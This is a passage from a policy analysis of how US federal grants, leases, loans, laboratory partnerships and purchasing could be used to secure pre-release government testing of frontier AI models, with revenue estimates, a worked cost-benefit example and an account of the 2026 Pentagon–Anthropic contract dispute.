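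Trump's June 2026 order directed OMB to seek funds for grants supporting AI tools that detect software vulnerabilities. A testing condition would also suit these grants. A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so testing it before release would be closely related to the grant's purpose.

NSF also gives researchers free computing through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot it launched in January 2024. AI companies take part mainly as donors. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in computing credits. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for more such partnerships and a permanent NAIRR operation.

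The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource does not require testing before release. The National Science Foundation could probably add a requirement for models trained on the program's computers, because it has broad authority to support research and would be setting terms for a resource it provides. Many academic teams could not afford to buy the same computing time. But one project's share is far too small to train a frontier model, so the requirement would mostly affect specialized models, such as those for biology.

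Other federal benefits are worth more to the AI industry, although several go to companies that do not build models.

| Benefit | Main recipients | Testing term now | Private substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act awards | Chip manufacturers | None | Investors and lenders, at a higher cost |
| Leases of federal land | Data center companies | None in the current order | Private land, if it has enough power |
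| Energy loans | Mostly power companies | None | Banks and bond investors |
| National laboratory partnerships | Most leading developers | None announced | None for classified nuclear expertise |
| Export packages | Groups of chip, cloud and AI companies | None announced | Private finance, without federal diplomatic help |

### CHIPS Act awards

Congress provided $39 billion in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 to help companies build chip factories in the United States. Intel, Micron, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC received the largest awards. For ten years, a recipient may not significantly expand its production of advanced chips in China, even with its own money. If it does, the Commerce Department can reclaim the whole award.

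Congress wrote that restriction into the statute, and Commerce added other terms. Commerce required companies that wanted more than $150 million to submit a plan for their workers' child care, although the statute contains nothing about child care. They also had to share part of any profits that greatly exceeded their forecasts. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted Intel's unpaid awards into a stake of almost 10% in the company. Officials can therefore change an award after signing it, if the recipient agrees.

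These are useful precedents for strict conditions, but chip manufacturers have no frontier models to submit for testing. Commerce could ask them to sell AI chips only to developers that accept testing, though it would struggle to connect that condition to a program for building factories. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, received no money from the program.

A separate federal tax credit covers 35% of a company's investment in a chip factory. The government can't negotiate a testing term for this credit, because any company that qualifies can claim it. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the administration to extend the credit to AI data centers. That would require an act of Congress, and Congress could limit the new credit to developers that let CAISI test their models.

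### Leases of federal land

President Biden came closest to exchanging a federal benefit for model testing. Six days before he left office, he signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). He told the Defense and Energy Departments to each look for at least three sites where private companies could build data centers for training frontier models.

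Any company that owned or operated one of these data centers had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. The memorandum was to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on models developed, modified, run or stored at the site, to assess national security and other significant risks. Companies also had to protect model weights to federal standards and work with the government on recurring assessments of models developed on the land.

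The order did not require evaluation before release. A company could have signed a memorandum that promised cooperation but set no dates and gave no access to a version with reduced safeguards. The duty also fell on the data center's owner or operator, which might be a cloud company with no control over its customers' models.

In exchange, companies would have received a large site with good access to power lines, and help with permits. They would have had to pay fair market value for the land, cover the cost of environmental reviews, and obtain enough new clean electricity to run the data center.

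Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025, and issued a new one on data center permits, according to the National Law Review. The new order, Executive Order 14318, also makes federal land available but has no provisions on evaluating models. The Energy Department has since offered four sites, according to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan*. Before the revocation, the department had listed possible sites but had not leased any under Biden's order. If a company had signed a lease, it would have remained bound, because revoking an executive order does not cancel contracts made under it.

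A future administration could bring the testing term back without new legislation. One statute lets the Energy Department lease land at sites it is closing or reorganizing, on terms it considers appropriate for national security or the public interest. Another gives the military similar power over land it does not currently need. Both statutes give officials more freedom than purchasing law does, but a court would probably still expect a term to have some connection to how the land is used.

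### An example of a lease with testing

Suppose the Energy Department leases 500 acres in South Carolina to a developer for 30 years. The lease requires the developer to offer CAISI any model trained there at least 45 days before making it available outside the firm, and CAISI has 30 days to test it. A model counts as trained there if at least 10% of its training computation took place on the site, or if the developer built it from such a model. Without this definition, the developer could avoid the test by doing the last stage of training elsewhere.

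The developer trains a biology model and plans to launch it on October 15, 2029. On August 31 it offers the model to CAISI. The testers work on servers inside the data center, so the weights never leave the building. Scientists from a nearby national laboratory help them judge the model's answers. On September 30 the testers report that the model can guide a novice through a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus.

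The developer now has 15 days to add safeguards. But the lease requires it only to offer the model for testing, so it can launch on October 15 without adding any. The department could have negotiated a hold on release, but that would have made the site less attractive and raised the same free speech questions as any other hold.

Unlike most procurement clauses, this lease would cover a model that no agency wanted to buy. If a cloud company built the data center instead, the department could require it to include the testing term in its customer contracts. The statute that restricts such requirements in commercial purchases would not apply, because the government would be a landlord rather than a buyer.

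A large developer could still avoid the term by training its most sensitive models at another data center. The department could extend the term to those models, but it would then be using a lease in South Carolina to control work in Texas. That would greatly weaken its argument that the term concerned the use of federal land.

Lease conditions would also be awkward to enforce. A one-gigawatt data center, which uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, can cost $50 billion including its chips. If it stood on 500 acres worth $20,000 an acre, the land would be worth $10 million, or 0.02% of the cost of the data center. The government would be unlikely to evict the developer over one missed test. It could more credibly threaten to charge extra rent for each day that an untested model was on the market, or to refuse to lease the developer more land.

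The department's bargaining power is greatest before the developer signs. The developer might well accept a 45-day test if the federal site could get electricity two years sooner than any private site, but it would probably choose private land if a site there could get power just as soon.

### Loans and electricity

Trump's July 2025 order also told Commerce to organize financial support for large data center projects, which can include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements (advance commitments to buy a project's output). A project can qualify with at least $500 million of investment or more than 100 megawatts of new electricity demand, according to LegisTrack, a website that summarizes federal documents. According to Arnold & Porter, the administration also holds that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger the usual environmental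 review. This would make even a modest loan more attractive, because it would not require a long review.

The Energy Department can by law set terms for the loans it guarantees, but its borrowers are often power companies. In November 2025 it lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity for 20 years. A term requiring AI testing in that loan would have bound Constellation, which has no AI models to test. The department could have asked Constellation to put the term in its contract with Microsoft, but testing AI has little to do with whether a reactor loan will be repaid.

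A testing requirement would fit better in a loan made directly to a developer. But the largest technology companies can borrow cheaply without federal help, so such loans would matter mainly to younger companies with less credit.

### The Genesis Mission and the national laboratories

In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that combines AI with the national laboratories' scientific data and supercomputers. The next month the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The program therefore includes most of the developers whose models the government would most want to test.

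These companies have little need for the national laboratories' computers. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago plans a machine with 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips, but xAI already had about 200,000 Nvidia chips at its Memphis site in 2025.

The laboratories have nuclear expertise that developers cannot buy elsewhere. If a model explained how to shape a component of a nuclear weapon, an ordinary testing company could not tell whether the explanation was correct, because the information needed to check it is classified. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency began testing Anthropic's models for such knowledge in 2024. Anthropic took part voluntarily, and the two later developed a filter that recognizes dangerous nuclear questions.

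Under the Stevenson-Wydler Act of 1980, a national laboratory can sign a cooperative research agreement with a company. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and data, but not money. The parties can keep some results confidential for up to five years, which would ease a developer's worries about trade secrets. A laboratory could offer to check a model's nuclear knowledge if the developer submitted it before release.

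The Genesis order requires rules on security and intellectual property for partners but does not require them to submit unreleased models. The department could ask for this when it negotiates more detailed agreements. Its bargaining position is not especially strong, because it wants the companies' models for its own scientists and would lose access to a developer's model if that developer left.

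### Export packages

Another July 2025 order created a program to sell complete American AI systems abroad. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centers, models and applications, and Commerce chooses which get priority for federal support. The administration wants to keep allies from depending on Chinese technology, according to Arnold & Porter. Companies must describe how they will keep the models secure, and Commerce could ask for CAISI's test results as evidence.

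Federal lenders have less freedom to require testing as a loan condition. The Export-Import Bank, which finances foreign purchases of American goods, may generally refuse credit for non-financial reasons only if the President finds that refusing would clearly advance U.S. policy in areas such as terrorism, nuclear proliferation or human rights. A President might be able to make that finding for a model that helps people build weapons, but not for every untested model.

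The model in an export package will usually be on sale in the United States already, so to get testing before release, Commerce would have to cover future versions too. A foreign hospital that buys a package will expect updates for years, so the developer could promise to let CAISI test each new version before any customer receives it. Large developers can sell abroad without this program and might not accept the delay.

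### Conditions aimed at state AI laws

The administration has been more willing to attach conditions to money for states, and it has done so to discourage them from regulating AI. In the Action Plan, it told agencies with AI-related funding to consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" and to limit funding where state rules might make that funding less effective, according to the AGORA copy.

Trump's December 2025 order told agencies to determine whether they could give discretionary grants only to states that had no conflicting AI law or signed a binding agreement not to enforce theirs, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. ISE Magazine's *New Executive Order Ties State AI Laws to BEAD Non-Deployment Funding* adds that the agreement would last for the funding period.

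The largest sum at stake is in BEAD, a $42.45 billion program that Congress created in 2021 to extend fast internet service. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) expects to have $21 billion left after paying for the planned networks. Trump told Commerce to deny the remaining money to states with "onerous" AI laws, as far as federal law allows.

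Commerce has not yet done so. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reports that the department missed a March 2026 deadline to publish the policy. By late September, when a bipartisan group of senators complained about the delay, it still had not said how states could use the money. NTIA opened another round of network construction on September 3 but left for later the guidance that must specify which states are barred, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026).

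The threat has had some effect anyway. Louisiana legislators stopped work on AI bills after the White House threatened the state's funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding*. Blair Levin, an analyst quoted by Fierce Network, had predicted that states might choose not to fight in order to get the money quickly. But ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order.

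NTIA has used the same program to press states on other laws. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California accepted its funding but said it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality rules and its rules on which carriers must serve every customer. About $1.4 billion was at stake. NTIA did not change its position, according to *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026).

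### How courts might treat these conditions

Courts cannot review the terms of the BEAD condition on AI laws until NTIA publishes them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) expects the legality of such conditions to vary by funding program. An article in Lawfare argues that the broadband statute does not authorize the condition, and that courts would want clear permission from Congress before letting an agency use broadband funds to reshape AI policy.

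States could also argue that AI laws are unrelated to broadband, or that the threatened loss of funding is large enough to be coercive. Trump's order tells Commerce to explain how differing state AI laws could undermine BEAD networks. A commentator quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* saw this as an attempt to show that AI laws and broadband are related. The explanation seems weak, because a law on chatbots does not make it harder to build rural broadband networks.

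NTIA may also face a procedural problem. In December 2025 GAO found that an earlier NTIA notice, which changed the BEAD rules and made states bid out their projects again, was a rule that NTIA should have sent to Congress (Cooley, *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA's BEAD 'Benefit of the Bargain' Rule*, 2025). A notice about AI laws would probably have to go to Congress too. But the broadband statute requires courts to uphold NTIA's decisions except in cases such as fraud or misconduct, which would make a challenge harder.

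Courts have ruled against comparable uses of other grants. A federal judge in Rhode Island permanently barred the administration from making public safety grants depend on states' cooperation with immigration enforcement (Law360, *DOJ Can't Tie State Grants To Immigration Enforcement*). In July 2026 a judge in Boston ruled that the administration could not make sweeping cuts under a clause that lets agencies end a grant that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities" (WDBO, *Federal judge bars Trump administration from using obscure clause*, 2026). *Judge blocks OMB from retroactively cutting grants to states* (Rowe, 2026) describes the blocked cuts as retroactive. An agency that wants testing should therefore put the condition in the original award rather than decide later that testing has become a priority.

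### Using state funding to require testing

Congress could encourage testing by attaching conditions to grants to states. Suppose it offered states $2 billion a year to protect hospitals and water systems from AI-assisted attacks. To qualify, a state would have to require frontier developers that do business there to offer CAISI their models for testing before release. If California accepted, its law could cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which are all based there, as well as developers that had never sought a federal contract.

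States could refuse the money, and the condition would be related to the money's purpose, because testing a model before criminals had access to it might reveal that it could be used to attack a hospital. Developers could still challenge the state law itself, for example by arguing that California was regulating sales in other states.

NTIA probably could not make testing before release a condition of the remaining broadband money. Congress let it approve other uses it finds necessary "to facilitate the goals of the program", as Roll Call notes, but those goals concern internet access. The administration would also have to reverse its policy. The Action Plan says that how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", and under the December order the administration could classify a state law requiring such testing as onerous.

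## How much leverage federal purchasing gives over AI firms

The federal government committed about $793 billion to contracts in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO's *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025 (interactive dashboard)* (2026). It is a major customer for aircraft and medicines but a small one for AI. If refusing a testing clause would lose a developer only 1% of its revenue, the developer may well refuse.

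### What the government spends on AI

Estimates of federal AI spending vary because researchers disagree about which contracts count as AI. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, found 1,743 new contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the description. Agencies had obligated (legally committed to pay) $7.2 billion under these contracts, which had a potential value of $91.8 billion.

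The larger figure consists mostly of ceilings, which are the most an agency may spend under a contract, and the agency can spend far less. A developer deciding whether to accept a testing clause should care about the money it will probably receive, so the $7.2 billion is the better guide. Spread over 31 months, that is roughly $2.8 billion a year, or about 0.35% of federal contract spending and about 0.1% of the $2.52 trillion that forecasters expect the world to spend on AI in 2026.

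The Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of the potential value. The Department of Health and Human Services, a distant second by number of contracts, has $138 million. A testing clause that only civilian agencies used would therefore put very little of that value at risk.

GovWin, a market research service for contractors, reports a lower figure for an earlier period. Its *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) puts AI contract obligations at $5.6 billion over three years, or about $1.9 billion a year. Searching contract descriptions for "AI" misses AI features in ordinary office software. It also picks up consultants and defense contractors that build no frontier models, so only part of the $2.8 billion goes to frontier developers.

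### Defense ceilings and one-dollar chatbots

In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department made agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. When the Department announced OpenAI's agreement, it obligated just under $2 million, about 1% of the maximum.

In May 2026 the Department agreed with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks. GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026) lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, but gives no dollar values.

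Civilian agencies paid almost nothing at first. Under GSA's OneGov program, which negotiates prices for the whole government, OpenAI offered ChatGPT in 2025 for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic also charged $1, Google charged $0.47 per agency, and xAI charged $0.42 per agency for 18 months. If all 441 federal agencies counted by Denford and colleagues had taken Google's offer, Google would have collected $207.27.

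Some of these prices have since gone up a great deal:

| Vendor | 2025 offer | Current offer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | Half price for usage until December 31, 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40% off usage |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Same price until February 28, 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | Same price until March 2027 |

OpenAI's new deal with GSA has no platform fee or spending commitment (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic's requires no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google's offer expired in November before the company extended it a second time (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). GSA has begun charging agencies for USAi.

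A deal with no minimum purchase is easy for either side to leave. An agency can stop using ChatGPT immediately if OpenAI refuses a test. But the agency has not promised OpenAI any revenue, so it has little to offer in exchange for a burdensome clause.

GSA says OneGov has saved $1.4 billion on AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees, or about $400 each. The estimate presumably compares what agencies paid with the vendors' normal prices, and many agencies would have bought much less at those prices. Still, the vendors must have expected something in return for nearly free products, such as later sales, experience with government work or goodwill. Those expectations give the government some leverage beyond what it spends.

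### Federal sales as a share of revenue

Anthropic published detailed accounts this fall because it was preparing to go public. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $33.2 billion over the first nine months, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At the third-quarter rate, it would take in about $68 billion a year.

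The accounts do not give federal sales separately, but the new discount allows a rough estimate. *Anthropic gives US governments 40% off Claude in a new GSA deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the deal should save the government an estimated $1 billion. If a 40% discount saves $1 billion, customers are paying $1.5 billion for usage that would normally cost $2.5 billion. That $1.5 billion would be 2.2% of Anthropic's annual revenue if all the savings came in one year, and less if they took longer. The federal share must be smaller still, because state, local, tribal and territorial governments can also use the deal.

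*Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, reports that no single customer provided more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That sets a firmer limit on the federal share if Anthropic counts the whole government as one customer, though the government's total may not include agencies' purchases of Claude through cloud companies.

OpenAI has filed for a stock market listing only confidentially, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, so outsiders have to rely on press reports, which put its 2025 revenue at about $13 billion. Its revenue has probably grown a good deal since, which would make the shares of revenue shown for OpenAI in the table too high. xAI merged into SpaceX in February 2026, so the table uses Elon Musk's forecast of SpaceX's 2025 revenue.

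| Company | Annual revenue | $200 million defense ceiling, if fully spent in one year | All $2.8 billion of yearly AI-labelled contracts, if one company got everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $68 billion (third-quarter 2026 rate) | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | About $13 billion (2025) | 1.5% | 22% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | $403 billion (2025) | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| Microsoft | $282 billion (year to June 2025) | No such award | 1.0% |
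| Meta | $201 billion (2025) | No such award | 1.4% |
| SpaceX, including xAI | About $15.5 billion (2025 forecast, before the merger) | 1.3% | 18% |

The last column shows a deliberately unrealistic case in which one company wins every contract that Denford and colleagues counted. Even then, the money would be less than 1% of Alphabet's revenue.

These shares can change quickly. Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in 2025, so its $200 million ceiling equalled 4.4% of revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, the same ceiling equalled 0.3% of annual revenue. xAI reportedly took in $107 million in the third quarter of 2025, and at that rate $200 million was nearly half of its annual revenue. A testing clause would have had the most influence on these companies when they were smaller.

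SpaceX and Microsoft do much more business with the federal government than their AI contracts alone. Musk said in June 2025 that NASA would provide $1.1 billion of SpaceX's revenue that year, or about 7%, and the military also pays SpaceX to launch satellites. Microsoft sells agencies office software and cloud services. Threatening to withhold all this business over an untested model would give the government far more leverage than threatening only a chatbot contract. The legal objections would also be stronger, because the tests would have even less to do with launching rockets than with an agency's use of a chatbot.

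### When a developer should accept a testing clause

A company that cares only about money should accept a clause if:

**federal profit + indirect gains > cost of testing + expected cost of delay + disclosure risk**

Federal profit means the profit the company would lose by giving up its federal sales. Indirect gains include extra sales to private customers who trust a tested model. Disclosure risk is the chance that testing leads to a leak, multiplied by the damage the leak would do.

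Suppose that, for a company like Anthropic, federal agencies account for $1 billion of the $1.5 billion in government sales estimated above, and the company keeps 30% of that $1 billion as profit. Anthropic's overall operating result is a poor guide to the value of one customer, because the company would have to pay to train its models whether or not agencies used them. That result went from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

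The other inputs are also assumptions:

- The company gains $100 million a year in profit from private customers.
- It releases four frontier models a year, and each test costs it $5 million in staff time and computing.
- Testing adds a 0.1% chance each year of a leak that costs $50 billion.
- Each new model raises monthly revenue by 10% over what the old model would have earned, and the company keeps 40% of the increase as profit.

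The 40% is close to the share of revenue Anthropic had left in the third quarter after spending 58% on computing and infrastructure. The 30% for federal sales is lower because of the discount.

At the third-quarter revenue rate of about $5.65 billion a month, a 30-day delay to one model would cost $226 million in profit. Four such delays a year would cost $904 million.

Under a hold, the finished model waits 30 days before every launch. Testing could instead run alongside the company's own release preparations. If those preparations would take at least 30 days anyway, and the test has a 5% chance of delaying a launch by a week, the expected cost of delay is only $11 million a year.

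| Per year | 30-day test during preparations | 30-day hold on each release |
|---|---|---|
| Federal profit | $300 million | $300 million |
| Indirect gains | $100 million | $100 million |
| Cost of testing | $20 million | $20 million |
| Expected cost of delay | $11 million | $904 million |
| Disclosure risk | $50 million | $50 million |
| Decision | Accept, $319 million better off | Refuse, $574 million worse off if it accepted |

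The company would accept the parallel test even with no indirect gains and half the federal profit. Its decision on the 30-day hold is less clear-cut than it looks, because it depends heavily on how much revenue a new model adds. If each release raised revenue by 3.6% instead of 10%, the company would barely accept the hold. If the increase stayed at 10%, it would accept a hold of about 10 days, or the full 30 days if federal sales reached about $2.9 billion, 4.3% of its revenue.

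The hold in the earlier illustrative clause would also cost the company much less than this one, because it applies only when testers find a dangerous capability. If the chance of a 30-day delay is one in ten, the expected cost is about $90 million a year, and the company should accept. An agency that wants the power to stop a dangerous launch would therefore do better to ask for a conditional hold than to make every model wait.

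The calculation leaves out competition. If a rival launched during the hold, some customers might switch permanently, which could cost the company far more than a month of extra sales. A hold on all the leading developers would hurt each of them less, but a rival that sells nothing to the government could still use the 30 days to win customers.

The disclosure risk is hard to estimate. If the same leak had a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss would be $500 million a year, and the company would refuse even the parallel test. Letting CAISI's testers work on the developer's own servers, without copying the weights, might therefore do more to win agreement than a higher contract price.

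### Developers that already allow testing

The five developers with voluntary CAISI agreements, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have already set up access and accepted some risk of a leak, so a contract requiring the same tests would add little burden. It would mainly stop them from withdrawing quietly when a test became inconvenient.

A clause would change more for developers without such an agreement, but federal purchasing gives the government little leverage over some of them. Meta, which is not among the five, gets nearly all its revenue from advertising, so losing federal AI contracts would hardly affect it. Chinese developers of open-weight models have even less to lose.

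Among the companies in the Pentagon's May agreements, Nvidia, Amazon and the startup Reflection are more promising targets. All three develop models and evidently want defense business, but NIST's announcements do not list any of them as having a testing agreement. If the Pentagon added a testing term to the May agreements, it could commit more developers to testing instead of repeating promises that others had already made.

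### Private customers and cloud companies

The Defense Department spent $521 billion on contracts in fiscal year 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts’ 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026). Its suppliers also buy AI, and if they spent 1% of that money on it, the total would be $5.2 billion a year, nearly twice the estimate for AI-labelled federal contracts. At that rate, a rule that suppliers could use only tested models on defense work would put much more revenue at stake than a rule covering only the department's own purchases.

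Banks and hospitals might voluntarily favor tested models too. A hospital choosing between two similar models could prefer the one that a federal center had tested, partly because that choice would be easier to defend after an accident. Such firms have followed federal standards before, as banks did with validated encryption.

Even a small increase in commercial sales from federal testing could matter. According to Sacra, Anthropic's customers that spend at least $100,000 a year provided $26.1 billion in revenue over the 12 months to September. At a 40% profit margin, raising sales to these customers by about 1% would produce the $100 million in profit assumed in the worked example. But nobody has measured whether federal testing increases sales. If every leading model had passed the same test, passing it would no longer help one developer take customers from another.

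Cloud companies could pass federal pressure on to AI developers. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also sell cloud services to the military. If Amazon let agencies buy only tested models through its cloud, a developer would have to accept testing or lose sales to every agency that buys through Amazon. But Amazon earns money when agencies use untested models, and it would have little reason to impose the same rule on its private customers.

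AI developers also need security clearances to do classified work, and only the government can grant them. A clearance lets a company's staff learn about foreign hacking threats and compete for intelligence contracts. But the government grants clearances based on whether it can trust people and companies with secrets, so it would have trouble justifying denying one to a company for releasing an untested public chatbot.

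Losing a federal contract can also damage a company's reputation. Anthropic warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that many customers have left.

### The government's dependence on its vendors

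The government loses leverage when it cannot easily do without a product. HHS gave all its employees access to Claude in December 2025. Alder (2026) reports in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* that in October 2026, as its existing discount was about to expire, HHS planned to award Anthropic a sole-source contract before holding a broader competition. An HHS official who asked for a hold on Anthropic's next model would have been in a weak position to negotiate, because refusing to sign could have left staff without a tool they used every day.

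Nearly free offers make this problem more likely. An agency can build its work around a chatbot while it costs $1, then find that changing vendors means retraining staff and rewriting software. Wilkinson describes agencies struggling with their dependence on promotional prices. If an agency instead pays by usage, a few heavy users can run up most of the bill, and overspending leaves the agency less money to offer for better terms.

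Some agencies also start in a weak bargaining position because the vendor approached them. In its study of AI purchases, GAO found that companies sometimes introduced products to agencies that had no specific AI requirements. Those agencies are unlikely to have decided what they want tested.

Using several vendors gives the government more leverage. With eight companies on its classified networks, the Pentagon can drop one that refuses a test and keep working with the others. GovWin makes a similar point about avoiding dependence on a single vendor. But if the makers of all the best models refused the same clause, the Pentagon would have to use worse models or give up the clause.

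### Whether a small customer can change a market

Scholars and companies disagree about how far the government can steer the AI industry through its purchases. The law professor David Rubenstein argued in *Acquiring Ethical AI* (2021) that federal purchasing could push the market towards more trustworthy products. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement was much less hopeful. It told GSA that the major developers sell on standard, non-negotiable terms. The Coalition's members have an interest in fewer rules, but its view fits the revenue figures.

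Supporters of a strong purchasing policy can point to airbags. In the early 1980s American carmakers were not selling airbags to the public, and GSA decided to buy some cars with them. General Motors opposed the plan, and only Ford bid. According to NHTSA, the federal car safety agency, GSA bought 5,000 Ford Tempos from the 1985 model year with driver-side airbags, and the Defense Department bought 300. In 1987 GSA ordered another 1,500 for $12 million, or $8,000 each (Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags*).

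Americans bought about 11 million new cars in 1985, so GSA's first order was less than 0.05% of the market, an even smaller share than the federal government now has of world AI spending. Yet Ford soon offered the airbag as an option to other buyers, and several insurance companies bought Tempos for their own fleets. By March 1989, airbags had inflated in 167 crashes involving the test fleets, and no driver in those crashes had a severe or critical injury. The purchases gave Ford experience making airbags in quantity and gave the public evidence that they worked.

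Regulation is a strong rival explanation for the spread of airbags that followed. By July 1988 Chrysler was making driver airbags standard in six of its car lines, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet (1988). But federal rules already required automatic belts or airbags in 10% of each manufacturer's 1987 cars and in all cars by the 1990 model year, so carmakers needed some form of automatic protection even without further GSA orders. In 1991 Congress went further and required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year.

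GSA's order probably made airbags more attractive than automatic belts for complying with the rules, though nobody can say by how much. GSA needed only one willing seller to show that the technology worked, and Ford could fit airbags to a few thousand cars without changing the rest. A testing clause could achieve something similar if one developer showed that CAISI could finish a useful test in 30 days without leaking secrets or delaying a launch. But that would not protect anyone from untested models released by other developers.

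GSA had much less success buying ordinary sedans cheaply in the 1960s. It could pay no more than $1,500 per car, a limit unchanged for ten years, while car dealers were paying more than $1,900 for intermediate-size models. According to Automotive Fleet, only American Motors bid when GSA sought 3,177 sedans for about $4.5 million, although GSA usually received three or four bids. The other manufacturers could sell their cars elsewhere for more. GSA considered asking Congress to raise the limit.

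That dispute was about price, not safety, but AI vendors could make the same choice. GSA is asking them for discounts of 40% or 50%, which reduce the profit a vendor would lose by walking away. In the worked example, the company would accept a 30-day hold on every release only if its federal customers paid about $574 million more a year for the same usage. Those customers pay $1 billion a year after a 40% discount that saves them about $670 million, so they would be giving up most of the discount.

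The government also failed to shift the market by requiring a technical standard. From August 1990, agencies had to ask for the OSI networking standards when buying new computer networks. Private customers and many agencies preferred the rival standards that the internet now uses. Vendors followed that larger market, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995.

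## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms

In February 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, threatened to exclude Anthropic from military work unless the company dropped two limits on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government responded with penalties that went far beyond the contract. This is the clearest test so far of what federal buying power can make an AI firm do, although the dispute was about using a model, not testing one.

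### The two limits

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the parties disputed few of them. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

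Anthropic's usage policy gave the military more freedom than ordinary customers. Officials could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

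In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials now wanted permission for "all lawful uses", and on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar language added to every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

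Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it did not, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

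### The order to stop using Claude

President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, he posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for agencies such as the Defense Department to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped Amazon, which sells cloud services to the military, from selling Claude to a hospital.

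The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on March 2, Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5, the Department's chief information officer told military offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to apply the ban to contractors' work for the Department.

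### Ways to exclude a vendor

The government had ordinary ways to stop buying Claude. An agency can terminate a contract for convenience. GSA can take a model off USAi, and its standard Schedule terms let either side cancel a contract on 30 days' notice. A company that loses business this way can still compete for the next contract. To keep it from competing, officials normally have to suspend or debar it, which involves giving it notice and a chance to respond.

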